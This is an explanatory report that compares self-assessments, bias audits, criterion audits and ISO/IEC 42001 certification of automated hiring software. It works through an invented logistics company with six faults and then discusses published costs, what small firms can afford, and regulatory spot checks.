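Few organisations will have assessors working inside them, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. An ordinary employer has to choose among questionnaires, audits and certificates. One way to compare them is to imagine applying each to the same faulty system.

### A constructed case

Suppose that a logistics company in New York City uses a vendor's software to rank job applicants, and interviews only those near the top. From January to September, 1,000 people applied. The company and its figures are invented, and so are six faults:

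1. Nobody at the company is responsible for updates to the model.
2. Women have an impact ratio of 0.72, meaning that their selection rate is 72% of men's.
3. The company has no record of the sex or race of 250 applicants.
4. Rejected applicants can appeal by email, but nobody reads the inbox.
5. The vendor changed the model in March, two months after the company last reviewed it.
6. Recruiters also use the software to hire shift supervisors, although the vendor's documentation covers only warehouse jobs.

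In October, the company goes through five assessments:

- **Candid self-assessment.** Staff from several departments have time to complete a detailed checklist and no reason to hide anything.
- **Pressured self-assessment.** A team completes the same checklist, but wants to launch the software at a second warehouse next week.
- **Narrow bias audit.** An auditor calculates the ratios that Local Law 144 requires and looks at nothing else.
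- **Broad criterion audit.** Auditors follow the procedure in BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*. Besides bias, governance and risk assessment, their criteria cover the questions in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), such as whether the system suits its actual use and whether the company monitors it.
- **Management-system certification.** A certifier assesses the company against ISO/IEC 42001, with the hiring software in scope. If only the vendor sought a certificate, the certifier would have no reason to look at the company's inbox.

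### Fault by fault

The checklist has a space for the name of whoever handles model updates. A candid team has to leave it blank, which exposes the first fault, but a hurried team can write "IT department" and miss it. The bias auditor works from selection figures and doesn't need to know who is responsible. The criterion auditors would probably find the gap by asking whoever is accountable for bias who approved the March update. A certifier should find it too, because assigning responsibilities is a basic part of a management system.

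Anyone who calculates the impact ratio will find the second fault. Among applicants whose sex is known, 125 of 500 men (25%) and 45 of 250 women (18%) advanced. The bias auditor has to calculate the ratio, and a candid team will do so if the checklist asks for a figure. The pressured team might say only that it "tested for bias", or use data from a month in which women did better. The criterion auditors would check the company's calculation but might still pass the software if the company justified the gap. A certifier who happened to read the test report would see the ratio, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum to compare it with.

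The missing records make that ratio uncertain. Suppose 25 of the 250 unrecorded applicants advanced. If all 250 were women, the women's ratio would be 0.56, and if all were men, it would be 0.90. The bias auditor has to report only how many applicants are missing, while the criterion auditors also require a statement of the uncertainty. A candid team would notice the blanks, but a team under pressure could leave the 250 people out without mentioning them. The certifier would notice only by looking at the applicant data.

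The unstaffed appeals inbox would be simple to fix, but an assessment could easily miss it. If the checklist item is only whether applicants can appeal, both teams can truthfully tick "yes", but the candid team would have to open the inbox to answer a request for figures. The bias audit does not cover appeals, although BABL AI says that publishing an audit's results helps applicants contest them. NTIA has no separate item on individual appeals, so the criterion auditors would probably check the inbox only if somebody had added a criterion for it. The certifier might ask for the complaints log and find it empty, either because nobody complained or because nobody read the complaints. A test email would help to establish which.

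Candour is less useful for the fifth fault, because the company may not know that the model changed. With nobody responsible for updates, the vendor's announcement could have gone unread. The pressured team would probably copy its answers from January. The bias auditor's figures combine both versions of the model, which can hide a large change:

| Period | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Women's impact ratio |
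|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 40 of 160 | 18 of 80 | 0.90 |
| After the update | 85 of 340 | 27 of 170 | 0.64 |
| Whole period | 125 of 500 | 45 of 250 | 0.72 |

The criterion auditors should find the change by comparing the date of the last bias test with the vendor's release record. A certifier would ask how the company controls changes, but might pick a different change as an example.

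A candid team should find the last fault if it includes a recruiter and reads the vendor's documentation, because recruiters know they use the software to hire supervisors. A pressured team could describe only the warehouse jobs. The bias auditor might combine the two kinds of job in one ratio. The criterion auditors have to ask about actual use. The certifier might compare the company's list of AI uses with how recruiters work, if the sample included hiring.

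| Fault | Candid self-assessment | Pressured self-assessment | Narrow bias audit | Broad criterion audit | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns updates | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Impact ratio of 0.72 | Likely | Possible | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Missing demographic data | Likely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Unstaffed appeals inbox | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
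| Model changed after review | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| Use outside documented purpose | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |

The table shows how likely each assessment is to expose each fault, judging from the procedures rather than measured detection rates. Measuring those rates would require giving many assessors a system with known faults and counting what they found. The judgements assume competent outsiders and truthful evidence. BABL AI acknowledges that companies can lie, hide problems or alter test results in ways its auditors can't detect.

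There is some evidence that self-assessments vary in quality as much as the first two columns suggest. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) examined ten completed human-rights impact assessments from Dutch public bodies, each with 57 questions. In four, the organisation answered most questions fully and gave reasons. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true, and the documents came from only five organisations, all volunteers. The weak answers may also have come from a lack of knowledge rather than pressure. Even the organisations with weak documents told the researchers that the exercise had started a useful discussion, which an auditor who read only the answers would not see.

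### Published costs

Most of the available prices come from companies that sell the service or help customers prepare for it. For bias audits, the source is Langley (2026), *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, written for the audit firm Bias Audit USA. For ISO/IEC 42001, the sources are two compliance software vendors, ISMS.online (*What Does ISO 42001 Certification Actually Cost?*) and Vanta (*Preparing for ISO 42001 certification*), and a consultancy, Elevate Consult (*Is Managed ISO 42001 Compliance Support Worth Your Budget?*).

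For self-assessment, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024), a regulator, estimated the cost of a privacy risk assessment, which its proposed rules required for software used in decisions about jobs, among other things. SoftwareSeni's *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB* gives a technology company's estimate for internal assessments in Europe. CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the European Commission's cost study, estimated the cost of a quality management system. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists prices for outside assessment.

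| Assessment | Cost or time | Source and year | Interest in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment | 120 staff hours, or $6,768 | California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024 | It was proposing the rule |
| Bias audit of one tool | About $1,500–$2,000; complex audits by large firms often cost five figures | Langley, 2026 | Bias Audit USA charges $1,950 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, up to 50 staff | £8,000–£15,000, 3–5 audit days | ISMS.online, undated | Sells compliance software |
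| ISO/IEC 42001, over 250 staff | £30,000–£50,000 or more, 10–20 audit days | ISMS.online, undated | Sells compliance software |
| ISO/IEC 42001, initial certification | $7,000–$20,000 | Vanta, undated | Sells compliance software |
| ISO/IEC 42001, first-year audit fees | $20,000–$50,000 | Elevate Consult, 2026 | Sells consulting |
| ISO/IEC 42001, total for 50–200 staff | $85,000–$150,000 | Elevate Consult, undated | Sells consulting |
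| EU conformity assessment by the provider | €9,500–€14,500 per system, plus staff time | SoftwareSeni, undated | Sells technology services |
| New quality management system for the EU | €193,000–€330,000, then €71,400 a year | CEPS, 2021 | Worked on the Commission's study |
| EU conformity assessment by an outside body | €6,535 to apply, €2,390 a day for the quality system, €4,356 a day for the technical file | BSI, 2025 | Plans to sell the service |

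These figures cover different things. The Californian estimate of 120 hours covers only the extra work of organising information that companies should already have. A complete risk assessment typically takes several employees months, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, and would cost much more. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency later dropped some requirements and cut its estimate of the hours by 10%. Regulators and businesses both have reasons to skew cost estimates, regulators downward and businesses upward. *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024), a memo for the state's Chamber of Commerce, predicted that the whole package of rules would cause a substantial net loss.

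The same Californian study estimated that a yearly cybersecurity audit takes 750 to 1,250 hours and costs $56,250 to $362,500, depending on the company's revenue. Even the lowest figure is about eight times the figure for the risk assessment. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the audit figure includes much more of the total work, and cybersecurity is a different subject. But it suggests that examining and testing a company's controls takes far longer than writing down what the company already knows.

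The certifier's fee may be less than half the total cost of certification, because the company also has to write policies, train people and collect records. Elevate Consult estimates that a mid-size organisation needs three to six months of full-time work, but it values staff time at $80,000–$150,000 in a heading and $30,000–$80,000 in the text below it. The consultancy benefits if companies think they need help, so its totals are rough guides at best.

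The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gave the largest European figure, warning that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, including a quality management system. CEPS replied that this was above its own estimate and that only a company without any such system would pay the full amount. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff had left the system out of their calculation because most AI companies already had one. The dispute was therefore mostly about how many companies had a quality management system before the law.

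A European vendor of hiring software can assess its own system, so it does not need to pay an outside body. For a product that does need outside assessment, the assessment would cost €31,553 at BSI's prices, including the application, assuming five days on the quality system and the minimum three days on the technical file. BSI was still waiting to become a notified body when it published these prices.

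### Can small firms afford it?

Part of the cost is the same for companies of any size. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the state's whole package of rules would initially cost a small business $6,058 to $38,225 and a typical one $6,058 to $65,312. The minimum is the same for both, but a small business has less revenue to pay it from. BSI offers discounts of 20% to micro companies and 15% to small ones, which would reduce the bill in the example to about €26,800 for a small company.

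Small employers also have too few applicants for a useful bias audit. If 5 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.80. If one fewer woman advances, it falls to 0.60. In 2023, Shea Brown, head of BABL AI, told the finance magazine CFO that small employers should have the vendor handle the audit because these employers "won't have enough data to do a real audit". If 200 of a vendor's customers shared a $20,000 audit, each would pay $100.

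A shared audit of the vendor's model cannot show whether a customer is leaving an inbox unread or using the software for the wrong jobs. A small employer can check both in an afternoon. A law could therefore require the vendor to do most of the testing and small customers to complete a short questionnaire. The vendor would also have to tell customers about each update and which uses it had tested.

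Public bodies can share staff as well as costs. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 pilot assessments that Dutch organisations struggled to find time for. Several could not take part for months because of staff shortages, and those that did found the process slow at times. The researchers suggested a pool of trained people to guide assessments at smaller bodies, and a quick preliminary scan to decide whether a full assessment was necessary.

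### Joining the methods

A self-assessment and a narrow bias audit would together cost the logistics company less than $10,000 at the prices above. They would probably expose most of the six faults if the team answered the self-assessment candidly, but if the team was under pressure, the company might learn only about the low ratio and the missing data. The company would therefore need to give teams a reason to be candid.

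One reason to complete a checklist and self-assessment is that an auditor will use the answers. NTIA expects self-assessments to be the starting point for many independent evaluations. The company could give the auditor its completed checklist, test results, change log and list of known problems, so the auditor wouldn't have to reconstruct them. But an auditor who looks only at what the team listed will miss what it left out. The auditor should choose some evidence independently, for example by asking the vendor for its release record and the recruiters for a list of every job they filled using the software.

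Most companies may never have a broad audit, so spot checks are also important. A regulator could visit a random sample of companies, email each one's appeals address, compare its current model version with the one last reviewed, and compare the jobs in the recruiters' records with the vendor's documentation. These checks could expose three of the six faults without any statistics. If the regulator visited a random 10% of companies each year, a company that hid a fault for five years would have a 41% chance of being visited in that time (1 − 0.9⁵). The sample should include companies that submitted no assessment, since they may have the most to hide.

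California's final rules would make such checks possible. Companies must report how many risk assessments they have done, and an executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true. The regulator or the Attorney General can require a company to hand over the full report within 30 days. The first submissions are due in April 2028, so there is no evidence yet on whether the rules make companies more careful.

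Random spot checks of self-assessments would partly address an objection raised in *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, by the software trade association BSA, that companies will examine themselves less thoroughly if they have to publish the results. BSA's members would benefit from confidentiality, but the argument is plausible because a team that expects its list of faults to become public may write a shorter one. With spot checks, the list can stay confidential while an outsider sometimes compares it with the facts. BSA would make assessments available to regulators during investigations, but a random check would not depend on anyone suspecting a problem first.

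Somebody also has to decide when an assessment is out of date. BSA would repeat it every year and after a material change to the system's purpose or the type of data it uses. Under that rule, the company would have to reassess when it started hiring supervisors, but perhaps not after the March update, even though women's ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.64. California requires an update within 45 days of a material change, which would help only if the company recognised the change as material. A safer rule for hiring software would be to recalculate the ratios after every model update and repeat the full assessment if they moved by more than a preset limit.

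As more depends on a system, the outside review should become deeper. For hiring software, the levels might look like this:

| Use of the software | Self-assessment | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules interviews | A quick preliminary scan | Random spot checks |
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter who reads every application | Full, and again after a change of purpose | Yearly bias audit and random spot checks |
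| Rejects applicants whom no recruiter looks at | Full, before launch and after every major update | Broad criterion audit before launch and every year, by an auditor the company did not choose |

The company in the example belongs in the last row because it interviews only people near the top of the ranking, although it might describe its software as merely advising recruiters. The level should therefore depend on something an inspector can check, such as how many rejected applications a recruiter opened. When an audit or spot check finds a fault that the self-assessment missed, the regulator can add a question about it to the next checklist. For example, after one visit to the logistics company, the regulator might require every employer to state when somebody last answered an appeal.
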